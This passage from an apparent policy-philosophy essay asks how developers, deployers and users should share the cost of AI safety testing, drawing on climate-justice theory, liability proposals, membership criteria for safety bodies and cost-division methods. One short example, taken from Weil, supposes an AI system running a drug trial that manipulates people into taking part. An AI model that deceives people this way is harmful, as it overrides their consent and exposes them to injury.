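The remaining ground starts from the people in danger. In *Cosmopolitan Justice, Rights, and Global Climate Change*, Caney argues that climate change is unjust because it damages fundamental human interests and leaves many people's rights unprotected. In a companion article, *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change* (2005), he argues that the polluter-pays principle is incomplete without a more general theory of justice and rights.

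If people have such rights simply as persons, their equality is non-relational. Relational equality, such as the kind Sangiovanni defends among fellow citizens, holds only between people who stand in some social relation. On the non-relational view, a patient in a country where the developer has no customers has the same claim to protection as one who lives next to its offices. A toddler also has the same claim, which was hard to explain by appeal to joint production.

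This is the most plainly egalitarian of the four grounds, but equal protection isn't always worth having. Page describes the "levelling down" problem, in which egalitarians must see something good in making the better-off worse off even when nobody gains. Removing the security systems of the best-defended hospitals would make protection more equal without helping any patient. A more sensible version gives everyone an equal claim to *adequate* protection. The worst-defended hospitals would then get help first, and spending need not be equal.

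The ground's weakness is that it identifies who has a claim but not who must meet it. Caney argues that anyone who accepts a duty not to harm people's fundamental interests should also accept some duty to protect those interests, since both duties rest on how much the interests matter. But patients could claim that protection from the developer, the sweet factory or their own government. To choose among them, people need a further ground, such as who created the danger or who can best afford to reduce it.

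### Four proposals for charging AI companies

Law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to make AI developers pay for the harm they cause. He writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that victims in the US usually have to prove negligence, and that courts tend to ask only whether the developer took the standard precautions, rarely whether it was reasonable to release the model at all. Weil would apply strict liability, which requires people who use dynamite or keep tigers to pay for the resulting injuries even if they were careful.

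Strict liability works badly when the damage is larger than the developer could pay. Weil proposes charging developers extra for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company would compensate them and also pay punitive damages for the much larger catastrophe that a system that deceives people might have caused.

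Whether punitive damages can motivate enough care depends on how common near misses are. Suppose a catastrophe would cost £500 billion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts can cover the risk by adding £500 million to each award, which a large developer could pay. If there are only ten, they would have to add £50 billion. Weil accepts that punitive damages are unlikely to motivate enough care in such cases.

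In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (October 2025), Friedman proposes making frontier firms cover one another's largest losses. If one firm caused £100 billion of damage and could pay only £20 billion, the others would owe the remaining £80 billion. Riskier firms would owe larger shares, and a formula might estimate each firm's risk from inputs such as computing power and AI revenue. Friedman expects this to lead firms to watch one another more closely and share safety tools that lower everyone's risk.

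Friedman defends the scheme mainly for its incentives and the extra money it would provide for victims. The scheme fits the risk-creator ground imperfectly, since firms would pay for a disaster that another firm caused. If the law counted the developer with the hospital model as a frontier firm, the scheme would also group it with its rivals, whether or not it had ever cooperated with them.

*Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier 2024) bases its proposal on a Vermont climate law. That law charges companies a share of the state's climate costs if they are responsible for roughly a billion tonnes or more of greenhouse gases. An AI version would charge developers for public spending on recovery from cyberattacks that their models made possible. It would also charge large companies that adopt AI so fast that many people lose their jobs. Vermont planned to spend some of its money on preparing for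 future disasters, so an AI fund could pay for testing and incident reporting.

Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes the most direct plan for funding shared work. The government would cover disasters too large for private insurers, and developers of the largest models would have to pay a fee for each training run, based on its risk. A regular survey of experts, including the developers, would supply the risk estimates. To encourage honesty, respondents would earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

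The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching scheme called quadratic financing. The government takes the square root of each developer's contribution to a project, adds the roots and squares the sum to get the project's total budget. If four developers give £1 million each, the project gets £16 million, of which £12 million is public money. If one developer gives £4 million alone, the project gets only that £4 million. The scheme therefore favours research that several developers find useful. It is also open to fraud, because a single developer posing as four could turn its £4 million into £16 million.

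The developer with the hospital model would owe Trout's fee if its training run was large enough, even if it never used the research the fee funds. Trout's plan therefore charges developers for risk and uses the money to fund a shared good, whether or not anybody has benefited from that good.

### Uncertain causes

AI risk is harder to measure than greenhouse gas emissions. As Page notes, a unit of greenhouse gas has the same warming effect wherever a country emits it, but AI risk has no such unit. A model that took twice as much computing power to train isn't necessarily twice as dangerous, and criminals might use three developers' models in one attack on a hospital. Frazier concedes that a superfund works only if the state can assign costs fairly and accurately, which he calls "a big if".

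Caney has a good reply to critics who reject the polluter-pays principle because it is difficult to apply. He argues that this difficulty doesn't make the principle morally wrong, and that applying rival principles also requires knowledge of causes. For example, hospitals can use anyone's money to repair their computers after an attack, but preventing the next one requires finding out how the last one happened. The ability-to-pay principle therefore removes the need to identify causes only when deciding who pays.

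Shared infrastructure can reduce the uncertainty, since incident records and independent tests help people trace harm to its source. A developer that keeps its records secret shouldn't be able to use the resulting doubt as an excuse for paying nothing.

### Harm that has not happened yet

Shue's principle concerns unfair advantages that a party has already taken. It can apply even to a model that hasn't hurt anyone, since hospitals that buy extra security because of the model already bear a cost.

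Even without that cost, there is a case for charging developers before any harm occurs. Suppose ten developers each release a model with a one-in-ten chance of causing £100 million of damage, and one of the models does. If developers pay only for actual harm, one owes £100 million and the other nine owe nothing, although all ten took the same risk. If the developer that owes the money has only £20 million, the victims lose £80 million. Charging each developer £10 million at the start would have raised the full amount, and some of it could have paid for tests that prevented the accident.

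The other grounds apply more easily to future harm. People in danger have a claim to protection before anything happens to them, and a rich firm can afford to help at any time. The firm might propose waiting, since people in the future will probably be richer. Caney rejects this argument in the climate case. Prevention is cheaper than dealing with the damage later, and it is wrong to knowingly let people be injured in the hope of compensating them afterwards.

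### Careful firms that are rich and careless firms that are poor

Suppose two developers are worth £10 billion each. One delayed its releases until outsiders had tested them, while the other became rich by skipping the tests. On a pure ability-to-pay view, they owe the same, which seems unfair to the careful one. Page raises the same problem using the example of a group of rich countries that had developed cleanly, and suggests we might ask less of them.

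Caney explains why a careful developer should pay less than a careless one. Either could object that a charge discourages investment or restricts its freedom, but only the careful one could add that it acquired its wealth justly. It therefore has a stronger claim to keep its money, though it should still contribute something. Caney doesn't offer a formula for how much less it should pay.

Friedman's formula could treat the careful developer badly. The developer has as much computing power and revenue as its rival, so a formula that used only those figures would rate the two as equally risky. A better formula would include test results, but somebody would have to pay for the tests first.

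Treating wealth as evidence of responsibility, a common shortcut, would overcharge the careful developer. It would also undercharge the developer with the hospital model, which created the danger, if that company is small. McLaughlin makes a similar link in climate policy, arguing that ability to pay can act as a proxy for historical responsibility and is also plausible in its own right.

Caney exempts polluters from payments that would push them below a decent standard of living. Carl Knight, in *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged*, objects that Caney asks too little of the poor even when they created the costs, and that he doesn't separate emissions that are hard to avoid from easily avoided ones. Knight's objection is even more persuasive against companies. A poor family may have to burn coal to keep warm, but a start-up doesn't have to release a dangerous model. If it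 can't afford to make the model safe, it can sell something else or close, and its staff can look for other jobs.

This is a problem for the way Page combines the grounds, at least as a model for AI. He would first decide who has enough resources to pay, then divide the cost among them by benefit, and then adjust the shares for past responsibility. The first step might exempt a small, reckless developer. Cut-offs can also have arbitrary results. Page criticises an Oxfam index that exempted countries scoring below 0.9 on a UN measure of development. Portugal scored 0.904 in 2004 and 0.897 in 2005, so a fall of 0.007 would have exempted it entirely. For AI companies, it would be better to exempt small developers from general contributions but not from the cost of risks they create.

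### Whether liability is enough

Someone might accept that developers must pay for harm but deny that they owe anything further. If courts charged developers for all the damage they caused, they would have a reason to buy any safety tool worth its price. A developer that judged a tool useless could ignore it and pay for any harm that resulted, and nobody would need to decide in advance which projects deserved money.

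Anthropic took a position close to this in a letter to California lawmakers about a pending bill. According to Weil, Anthropic favoured "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes" over enforcement before any harm occurred. But the letter was about what the law should enforce, so a company could agree with it and still think it had a moral duty to fund safety research.

Liability might also encourage developers to use shared tests. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that US courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not just by common practice. In 1932 a court held a tugboat's owner at fault for not having a working radio receiver aboard, even though few tugs carried one, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost. A court could similarly blame a developer for ignoring a cheap, well-known test. That risk gives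 developers a reason to run the test, but not to help pay for it.

Weil, one of the strongest supporters of liability, concedes that it doesn't solve this problem. Most developers will probably underinvest in safety research even if they expect to pay for the harm they cause, because they can't capture most of the research's benefits. Liability could make the testing tool in the earlier example valuable to all five developers, but each would still do better by leaving the others to pay for it. Trout thinks liability still helps, because only the developers have to coordinate, rather than their many potential victims.

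Catastrophes are an even harder case. A bankrupt developer can't pay, and no payment can compensate people who have died. US law caps what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident, but, as Kierans and colleagues observe, the cap doesn't limit the harm an accident can do. The victims or the public have to bear any losses above the cap.

Weil suggests that prizes, government subsidies and philanthropy could fund the research that liability leaves out. This might work, but it doesn't show that developers have no duty to contribute. If taxpayers fund research to control the dangers of a company's models while the company keeps the profits, they are paying to fix a problem the company created. The view that liability is enough is much stronger for risks that are small enough to insure and that a developer can reduce by itself. A developer whose chatbot sometimes gives customers the wrong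 refund can pay them back and fix the fault, and it is hard to see what else it would owe.

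## Who belongs to the cooperating group

A developer can owe money for the risk it creates even if it has never worked with anyone. But under the fair play and joint production accounts, parties owe contributions only within a cooperating group, the set of parties who have such duties to one another. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a developer owes $10 million or nothing just because they include different parties in the group.

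### Sugden's rule

In *Reciprocity*, the economist Robert Sugden (1984) tries to explain how services like Britain's lifeboats survive on donations. He assumes that most people think free riding is wrong, and he proposes a precise rule they might be following. Suppose everyone else in a woman's group spends at least ten hours a year on a public good. If the amount she would most like each member to spend, herself included, is ten hours or more, she owes the others at least ten hours.

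In the earlier example of five developers, each can pay $10 million towards a testing tool, and each payment is worth $4 million to every developer. Suppose A and B have paid. If C also pays, each of the three gains a net $2 million. C prefers this to none of the three paying, so under Sugden's rule it owes $10 million, even though it would gain $8 million by using the tool without paying.

D and E have paid nothing, but C still owes its $10 million. Sugden allows any collection of people to count as a group, so A, B and C are a group whatever the others do. D and E each owe the same amount, because each also forms a group of three with A and B. If the group had to be the whole industry, C would owe nothing, because not all the other members are paying. A and B could stop paying for the same reason, so one developer that refused to pay could cancel everybody's duty.

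A couldn't create this duty alone. If only A and B paid, each would lose $2 million, so B would prefer that neither paid and therefore owes A nothing. Sugden admits that people who follow his rule can all end up giving nothing, even though all would contribute if they knew the others would. He considers a stricter rule that everyone must give whatever they would like everyone to give, regardless of what the others do. This rule would get the tool built, but he thinks few people would accept a duty to help others who refuse to help them.

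On Sugden's account, a party can belong to a group without joining anything, but it owes nothing to people whose efforts don't benefit it. A shoe shop that gets no benefit from the testing tool would prefer that everyone pay nothing, so no group of payers has a claim on it. A sixth developer that values each payment at $2 million would owe $10 million once five others had paid, because the six payments together would be worth $12 million to it.

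The rule depends on what each party actually wants, which is a weakness. A developer that sincerely but carelessly believes the tool is worthless would owe nothing, whereas Cullity would say that it ought to have known better.

### Five tests of membership

Benefit is only one possible test of who belongs. Suppose several frontier developers run a scheme that tests new models for the ability to help with cyberattacks and keeps a public register of incidents. Members agree not to release a model that fails the tests. A party might belong to the cooperating group because it:

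- contributes money, work, access or information to the scheme;
- benefits from the scheme;
- accepts the scheme's rules;
- is affected by the scheme's decisions, for better or worse;
- creates some of the risk that the scheme addresses.

The table applies these tests to seven parties. One develops open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. The scheme is invented, and some answers would change with its details.

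| Party | Contributes | Benefits | Accepts the rules | Affected by decisions | Creates the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Yes, as a funder | Yes | Yes, once it signs | Yes | Yes |
| Open-weight developer | Only if it takes part | Yes | Only if it signs | Yes, if customers expect the same tests | Yes |
| Small deployer | If it reports incidents | Yes | Rarely | Yes, if its supplier's model fails | Slightly |
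| Casual user | Rarely | Slightly | No | Slightly | Rarely |
| Person who never uses AI | No | Yes, through fewer attacks | No | Yes, if an attack hits their hospital | No |
| Country with no AI industry | Perhaps, with staff or reports | Yes | Only if it joins | Yes | Hardly |
| Future people | No | Yes, if the work lasts | No | Yes | Not yet |

Only the frontier developers that run the scheme pass all five tests. The tests give the most conflicting results for people who never use AI and people who don't exist yet. The scheme protects both groups without their doing anything.

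Contribution can't be the test of who must contribute. If only contributors belonged, a developer that gave nothing would be outside the group and have no duty to give. Contribution is a better test of who can claim a return, which is how Sangiovanni uses it.

Being affected by a decision gives someone a reason to want a say in it, but it's a poor reason to charge them. Suppose the scheme stops the release of a model that a hospital had planned to use to read scans. The hospital's patients may have a good complaint if nobody considered them, but it would be strange to make them help fund the scheme.

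Creating the risk is a good reason to charge a developer, but the developer with the hospital model would owe this debt even if no scheme existed. The test therefore helps identify who should pay but does not show that they are cooperating with one another.

Benefit seems the best of the five tests for duties of fair play. It includes almost everyone, since almost everyone is safer if there are fewer cyberattacks. Membership can be this broad because it needn't demand much of each member. The party-invitation writer and her neighbour who never uses AI both belong, yet each might owe too little to be worth collecting.

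Countries can belong to the cooperating group, as people and firms can. Ronzoni and Valentini, in *Global Justice and the Role of the State*, describe an account on which a collective is an agent if it can form something like beliefs and desires and act on them, and can have duties if it can also respond to moral reasons. They think many states meet these conditions, but a market doesn't because it has no central way of making decisions. By the same reasoning, a foundation that publishes open-weight models can owe a contribution, but "the open-source community" can't unless it organises.

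Future people can't owe anything to a scheme that exists now, since they can neither pay nor refuse to, but they might still have a claim on it. If developers put all their money into tests that will be useless in two years and neglect records that could prevent accidents for decades, they are treating later people's safety as unimportant. If the register still exists in thirty years, the people who rely on it then could owe one another its upkeep on the same grounds as its users today.

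### Why a group can't vote on who belongs

The scheme's members might propose to decide who belongs by voting. Suppose there are five frontier developers and four open-weight developers, and the question is whether to admit the open-weight developers. Three of the frontier developers are opposed because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The other two and all four open-weight developers are in favour. The proposal fails by three to two if only the frontier developers vote, but passes by six to three if all nine do.

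No one has changed their mind between the two votes. The result depends on who may vote, which is what the vote was supposed to decide. An earlier vote on who may vote would have the same problem. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, and it arises for countries as well as clubs.

Letting the founders decide who belongs is the simplest rule, and it is reasonable for a chess club, because anyone the club turns away can start another. It is less reasonable for a scheme whose standard every customer comes to expect, since the founders would then be setting rules for their competitors merely because they had started first.

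Another proposal is to give a vote to everyone the decision affects. But who is affected depends on what the group decides. If it makes rules only for models that companies keep on their own servers, open-weight developers may hardly notice. If it requires that developers be able to withdraw any model, open-weight developers may have to close. The vote could instead go to everyone whom any possible decision might affect. For a scheme that deals with catastrophic risks, that is nearly everyone alive, as well as future people, who can't vote.

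A legislature could also set the membership by law. This would end the argument in practice, and if people outside the industry elect the legislature, it would be fairer than letting the founders choose. However, it depends on an earlier decision about who belongs to the country, and a model released in one country can harm people in another.

Sugden's rule avoids the circularity because nobody has to decide who belongs. If A and B have contributed, and C benefits enough, C owes a contribution whether or not anyone has voted to include it. People will still disagree about who benefits and by how much, but they can argue about that using evidence. The rule doesn't cover who should choose the tests or spend the money, so a scheme still needs a procedure for those decisions.

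As a reasonable compromise, the founders could start with temporary rules, publish the conditions for joining, and let somebody independent hear complaints from those they reject. The founders would still have more influence than they deserve at first, but if everyone waited for a perfectly chosen electorate, nobody would ever start.

### Declining to join

A firm that declines to join a scheme avoids the duties that come only from joining. For instance, if members have promised to pay a fee for several years, a firm that never made that promise isn't bound by it. It is harder to say what a firm owes if it declines to join but keeps getting the benefits.

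A developer probably owes no contribution if the scheme's members can exclude it and it accepts exclusion. For example, it might neither send warnings to a members-only channel nor receive any. But if the scheme also makes an industry-wide disaster less likely, the developer gets that benefit without joining. Sugden says that groups "need not be formally constituted organisations", so on his view the developer can owe a contribution to the members of an organisation it has never joined. Simmons would disagree unless the developer had accepted the benefit in some way.

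Sugden's view is more plausible for firms that sell similar products to the same public. If only firms that signed up had the duty, those that cared least about safety could avoid it by not signing. But a developer may have a good reason to stay out if the organisation is badly run. It could do its share separately, for example by publishing its own tests or giving outside testers access to its models. Sugden's rule would allow this because it requires effort towards the public good, which need not be a membership fee.

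Sometimes a firm has no real choice about joining. Countries are formally free to leave the World Trade Organization, but Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argue that "opting out is not a real option" because a country outside it would lose too much trade. They conclude that such bodies owe the people they govern "inclusion", which is less than the equality that a state owes its citizens.

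Something similar could happen to a small AI developer. If every large customer and cloud provider required a certificate from the scheme, the developer could stay out only by giving up most of its business. It would be misleading to say it had freely accepted the scheme's rules, so its signature would not be enough to justify them. The developer would also have a stronger claim to a say in those rules.

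### Keeping willing contributors out

The opposite problem arises when a developer wants to contribute but the members don't want to include it. Suppose ten developers' models share a weakness that lets criminals get around their safeguards. Five of the developers, who belong to a channel for sharing warnings, find the weakness and fix their own models. A sixth has offered to pay the fee and share everything it knows, but the members have refused to let it join.

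They may have a good reason. Warnings about how to defeat a model's safeguards are dangerous in the wrong hands, and the sixth developer may have leaked secrets before. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes how the Forum worked with its members' experts and lawyers for a year to define what they would share and set up legal protections. Extending such an arrangement to a new firm quickly would be hard.

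Other reasons for excluding the sixth developer are much worse. The members might want customers to think that its model is less safe than theirs, or they might not want to share their votes. Under Anderson's test, the members could tell the developer to its face that they can't trust it to keep this secret, but they could hardly tell it that they want its product to remain dangerous.

If the members turn the developer away, they can't accuse it of free riding for not paying the fee. It may still owe something for the lower risk it enjoys, but it can contribute in another way.

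The public's complaint is stronger than the developer's, because the people whom criminals could harm with the other five models have done nothing to deserve being left out. Admitting the sixth developer would help with only one of those models. But membership of a scheme, a share in its benefits and a say in its decisions can be granted separately, so the members could warn all five developers about this one weakness without giving any of them a vote or access to the rest of the channel.

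### Whether the group stops at a border

Political philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether duties of equality hold between people in different countries. They were mostly writing about wealth, but both sides' arguments also apply to an international safety scheme.

The dispute began with Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing what place they would have in society. He thought they would allow inequalities only if these helped the worst-off, but he applied this principle only within a single country. Charles Beitz objected in 1979 that trade and politics already tie countries together in a global scheme of cooperation. He argued that the people choosing the principles therefore shouldn't know their nationality either, and that they would then choose principles that protected the worst-off people in the world.

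Beitz's argument would presumably put an AI developer in California in the same cooperative scheme as a farmer in a country with no AI industry, if the global economy connects them. Barry replied that trade isn't the right kind of cooperation. If he is right, a country that only buys AI products hasn't entered a cooperative scheme with the companies that sell them.

Others think coercion matters more than trade. According to Ronzoni and Valentini, Michael Blake holds that everyone in the world is entitled to enough resources to lead an autonomous life, and that people within a state can also claim equality because the state forces them to obey. This coercion threatens their autonomy, and Blake thinks the state can justify it only by giving them all equal access to basic freedoms and goods and equal control over how it uses its power.

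Thomas Nagel goes further, arguing that justice applies only where institutions coerce people and claim to act in their name, as a state does when it makes laws for its citizens. Outside the state, people have only humanitarian duties, such as preventing starvation. On this view, a law that made developers pay for testing would have to be just to the people who live under it. A voluntary scheme among companies from several countries would not raise questions of justice, although its members might still have a humanitarian duty to warn foreigners about an attack.

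Sangiovanni replies that a state's residents owe one another equality because of the basic collective goods they provide together, not because the state coerces them. If a working state temporarily lost its power to force anyone, he argues, its residents would still owe one another equality. He thinks the global order can't provide such basic goods by itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though, he allows for duties across borders that cover whatever public goods the international system does produce. On this view, the members of an international testing scheme could owe one another a fair division of its protection and its costs without having a duty to narrow the income gap between their countries.

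Heaney accepts Sangiovanni's principle but argues that people in different states can also meet its conditions. He imagines Alan, who lives in a rich country and owns a mine in a poor one. Bernardo works in the mine for low pay, and his country's institutions are too weak to help him. Alan's profits help him pursue his plans, and the tax he pays on them helps maintain his country's institutions. Heaney concludes that Bernardo helps provide Alan's collective goods, just as the poor do for the rich in Sangiovanni's minimal state, and that Alan owes him equality in return. He would tax such investments and use the money to make the relationship more equal.

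Such ownership is common. Heaney cites estimates by the economist Thomas Piketty that non-Africans own about 20% of Africa's capital and around half of its manufacturing capital. Heaney also argues that when rich democracies buy oil and minerals from poor autocracies to provide for their own people, they rely on the citizens of those autocracies.

Heaney's comparison is weakest where it infers cooperation from income. Bernardo's work does increase Alan's taxes, but so does a foreign company that buys minerals from the mine, and few people would call that company a partner in running Alan's country. Heaney answers that the relationship between Alan and Bernardo isn't merely economic, because foreign ownership can keep the institutions of Bernardo's country weak. This is a good reason to think that Alan is wronging Bernardo, but it is less clear why it would mean that they provide anything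 together.

His argument works better for some AI workers. Suppose the contractors who label abusive conversations for a shared safety test live in a country with no AI industry. They still contribute directly to the collective good, rather than through an investor's taxes. Miners who dig up metals for computer chips are more like Bernardo, because their work supports the AI industry but isn't part of any arrangement to make it safer.

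Ronzoni and Valentini think neither Blake's argument nor Sangiovanni's confines equality to the state. The European Court of Human Rights protects people in many countries, and the euro ties together countries that set their own taxes. If shared coercion or cooperation creates duties of equality, these institutions should create some too. Greeks could demand an equal share of the euro's benefits and burdens and equal control over how officials run it, though not the same standard of living as Germans. Maffettone similarly argues that providing basic public goods often depends on the international system.

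This is the most useful view for AI safety because the group can change with the activity. Every country whose hospitals use the same incident register could belong to one group for maintaining it, while another group could include only the countries that enforce a common release rule. Nobody would first have to decide whether the whole world is one cooperative scheme.

Some philosophers object that there can't be demanding duties of equality worldwide because no organisation can fulfil them. Ronzoni and Valentini reply that states can't fully protect equality at home either, when companies and investors can move to countries with lower taxes. If a duty disappeared whenever no organisation could fulfil it, very little would count as an injustice. They suggest that people should do what they can to create the missing institutions. On this view, the lack of an international testing body would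 be a reason for governments to help set one up, although it wouldn't settle how much each of them should do.

### Who belongs to the existing bodies

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives three criteria for membership. A firm must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, have a track record of safety, and clearly intend to contribute. The Forum's *Membership* page, as it stood in September 2024, was more specific. Firms had to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks, have safety reviews that could delay or stop a release, and help fund the Forum's work for at least three years.

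The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model fairly broadly, as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A company whose model would have been the best in the world a year ago can therefore qualify, and the definition does not exclude open-weight models. However, most deployers and all casual users are too small to qualify.

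The Forum's criteria combine several of the five tests. Contribution matters, but firms only have to promise it, so they can join before they have given anything. They must also accept certain rules and a belief about risk. A developer that thinks people exaggerate the dangers of AI couldn't honestly have made the public acknowledgement. Benefiting and being affected don't count as grounds for membership. The operating board consists of representatives of the member firms.

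Contributing to shared safety research is not enough for membership in the Forum. The AI Safety Fund, which the Forum now manages, has received money from AI companies and also from Schmidt Sciences, two other foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The foundations and Tallinn don't develop or deploy frontier models, so they can't meet the Forum's first criterion.

The Forum's rules fit the risk test least well. The first criterion selects companies that can build very capable models, which are plausibly the ones that create the most risk. But the second excludes companies with poor safety records, so a careless developer, which may owe the most for the risk it creates, can't join. This exclusion makes sense for an organisation whose members trust one another with secrets, but it makes the membership list a bad guide to who should contribute to shared infrastructure.

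Governments set up a separate network in 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government later announced its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and became its coordinator. UK AISI lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes describes the members as the leadership of their AI safety institutes and offices, so in practice a government seems to need such a body to take part. It does not need a frontier developer, since Kenya belongs without one. China is not a member, although several of its companies develop leading open-weight models. France is represented twice, by its own institute and through the EU.

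The network fits the benefit test better than the Forum does. Its mission statement expresses the hope that "countries at all stages of development" will share the benefits of AI, and governments can speak for citizens who have never used AI. But most countries aren't members, and those too poor to set up an institute may most need the tests that other countries run. Members could share their results with these countries now and let them contribute later, for instance by testing models in languages that the richer members don't speak.

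## What developers, deployers and users each owe

A frontier developer, a shop with a chatbot and a customer who asks the chatbot about a refund can all benefit from shared testing. But they can contribute very different things, and some have much stronger reasons to contribute. The table applies the grounds discussed so far to typical cases, though others could reasonably rate some of them differently.

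| Party | Fair play | Joint production | Risk it creates | Ability to pay | What it should give first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Strong if it uses shared tools | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Access to its models, then money |
| Small developer | Strong if it uses shared tools | Moderate if it helps with the work | Depends on the model | Weak | Access, plus a small payment |
| Deployer | Moderate | Moderate if it reports incidents | Depends on the use | Varies | Incident reports |
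| Organisation that uses AI | Moderate | Weak | Usually weak | Varies | Incident reports |
| Individual user | Weak | Weak | Very weak, except for misuse | Weak | A report of any serious harm |

### What developers owe

The best reason to ask a developer to contribute is the risk it creates. Fair play is a further reason if the developer runs shared tests or relies on an incident database. A developer's wealth affects how much it owes more than whether it owes anything.

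A developer should first provide records of its own failures and access to its models, because nobody else can. If it gives a testing body $100 million but no access, the body can hire excellent staff, but they will know nothing about the developer's next model.

The risk that outsiders could leak trade secrets is a poor reason for developers to refuse all outside tests, since companies routinely show secrets to financial auditors. Developers can reasonably require confidentiality agreements and secure rooms, and hold back details that a test doesn't need.

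Another objection is that developers aren't responsible for what others do with their models. Participants in the Singapore roundtable that Norhashim describes compared developers with universities, which aren't held responsible for their graduates' actions. They also asked whether a developer is more like a supplier of raw materials or a maker of components. A component maker carries more liability if it makes significant design choices, partly because it may be the only party that knows about the component's faults. Most large models seem closer to components. The university comparison is also imperfect because graduates make different mistakes from one another, whereas a fault in a model can appear in every product that runs on it.

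Developers can also contribute computing power, but it is easy to overvalue. Suppose a developer owes $40 million and offers computing time that it normally sells for $10 million but can supply for $4 million. If the testing body credits the computing time at its sale price, the developer pays the other $30 million in cash and spends $34 million in total, while a rival that owes the same amount and pays it all in cash spends $40 million. It would be fairer to credit the computing time at what it costs the developer, and only if the body needs it.

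Companies that use shared tools can often help maintain them with little effort. Suppose twenty teams rely on the same testing toolkit and each spends two days repairing the same fault. Together they spend forty days. If the first team had spent an extra half-day preparing its repair for the others, the total would have been two and a half days. Even a company too small to pay a fee has little excuse for keeping such a repair to itself if it benefits from the toolkit.

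A small developer can owe as much access as a large one, because a model can be dangerous regardless of its developer's revenue. Publishing an open-weight model gives outsiders a lot of access, since they can test their own copies. But nobody can withdraw the model once it is published, so the developer should also let evaluators examine it before release.

### Whether deployers should pay only for their own uses

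A hotel with a booking chatbot might say that it shouldn't help pay for tests of whether the underlying model can design a virus. The hotel uses the model only for bookings, can't repair it, and already pays the developer for a working product. On this view, a deployer should pay only for tests of its own uses.

This is reasonable for the virus test, but the meaning of "its own uses" matters. Suppose a shop, a bank and a hospital all use one model. All three need a $3 million privacy test, which checks whether the model leaks customers' personal details. The bank also needs a $1 million fraud test, and the hospital needs a $2 million medical test. If each pays only for tests that nobody else needs, the bank pays $1 million, the hospital pays $2 million, and nobody pays for the privacy test. If they split the cost of each test equally among those that need it, the shop pays $1 million, the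 bank $2 million and the hospital $3 million, which covers the full $6 million. The deployers' claim is fair only if they accept this second way of dividing the cost.

The shop, the bank and the hospital could still complain about paying twice. If the developer has paid for the privacy test and included the cost in its price, they have already paid for the test through that price. A testing body should therefore find out what the developer's price covers before it bills deployers for the same test.

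A deployer's knowledge is often more useful than its money. The hospital may be the first to notice that the model confuses two drugs with similar names. Reporting the error might take a manager two hours and protect patients in a hundred other hospitals. Refusing to report it because the developer is at fault would be odd, since the developer doesn't know about it. The duty to report is stronger if the deployer has chosen a risky use, such as recommending doses with a model that the developer tested only for general conversation.

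Large deployers can do more than small ones. Norhashim reports that banks negotiate specific terms with developers because the law holds banks directly liable for failures and biases in their AI systems. Other deployers may have so few developers to choose from that they must accept the terms offered. A bank could use its bargaining power to obtain test results and permission to share them. A corner shop can't do this, so it owes a report when something goes wrong and perhaps a small payment included in the price of its chatbot.

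### Whether users have already paid

Some users are large organisations. A bank whose accountants rely on an AI assistant should report serious faults for much the same reason as the hospital, and it can afford to contribute if it benefits from shared tests. Individuals have less to give, and might say they have already contributed through the prices they pay and the data they provide.

Customers sometimes already fund shared testing through the prices they pay. Suppose a developer with 500 million paying customers gives a testing body $60 million and raises its annual price by 12 cents. The customers then bear the whole cost, and charging them separately would make them pay twice. But if a rival contributes nothing and keeps its price down, the developer may be unable to raise its own, in which case its shareholders bear the cost. And if the developer gives the testing body nothing, its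 customers have not funded any shared testing through their purchases.

The claim about data is weaker. A person who lets a company use her conversations in return for a free chatbot may owe the company nothing more, but the testing body hasn't received anything. Her data is a reason to ask more of the company that profits from it. But if users agree and the company shares their data with evaluators, a few thousand conversations in which a model gave dangerous advice could be more useful to a testing body than small donations from the same users.

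An individual user owes very little. She shouldn't use the model to hurt people, and she should report serious harm it causes if she can do so in a few minutes. As a citizen, she can also support a fair levy on AI companies, even if it adds a few cents to her subscription. Companies have a stronger duty to support such a levy because they have more influence. A developer that gives a testing body $1 million and spends $5 million lobbying against a fair levy may leave the body worse off than if it had done neither. It may still oppose an unfair levy.

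### Dividing $120 million

When several parties owe money, they need a way to divide the bill. For example, a hypothetical testing body costs $120 million a year, and three developers have agreed to fund it. Developer A has annual revenue of $60 billion, B has $30 billion and C has $10 billion. A, B and C benefit from the body's work in the ratio 5 to 4 to 1.

If A, B and C split the $120 million cost equally, each pays $40 million. If they divide it in proportion to revenue, A pays $72 million, B $36 million and C $12 million, because they earn 60%, 30% and 10% of their combined $100 billion. If they divide it in proportion to benefit, in the ratio 5:4:1, A pays $60 million, B $48 million and C $12 million.

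Another method applies when the developers need different amounts of testing. C's models are simple, and testing them adequately costs $30 million a year. B's testing costs $60 million and includes everything C needs. A's costs $120 million and includes everything B needs. Suppose the developers join one at a time and each pays whatever it adds to the cost. If C joins first, it pays $30 million, B then adds $30 million, and A adds the last $60 million. But if A joins first, it pays the full $120 million and the others pay nothing. To avoid favouring anyone, the method averages each developer's payments over every possible order. This average is called the *Shapley value*, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley.

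| Order of joining | A adds ($ million) | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 510 | 150 | 60 |
| Average | 85 | 25 | 10 |

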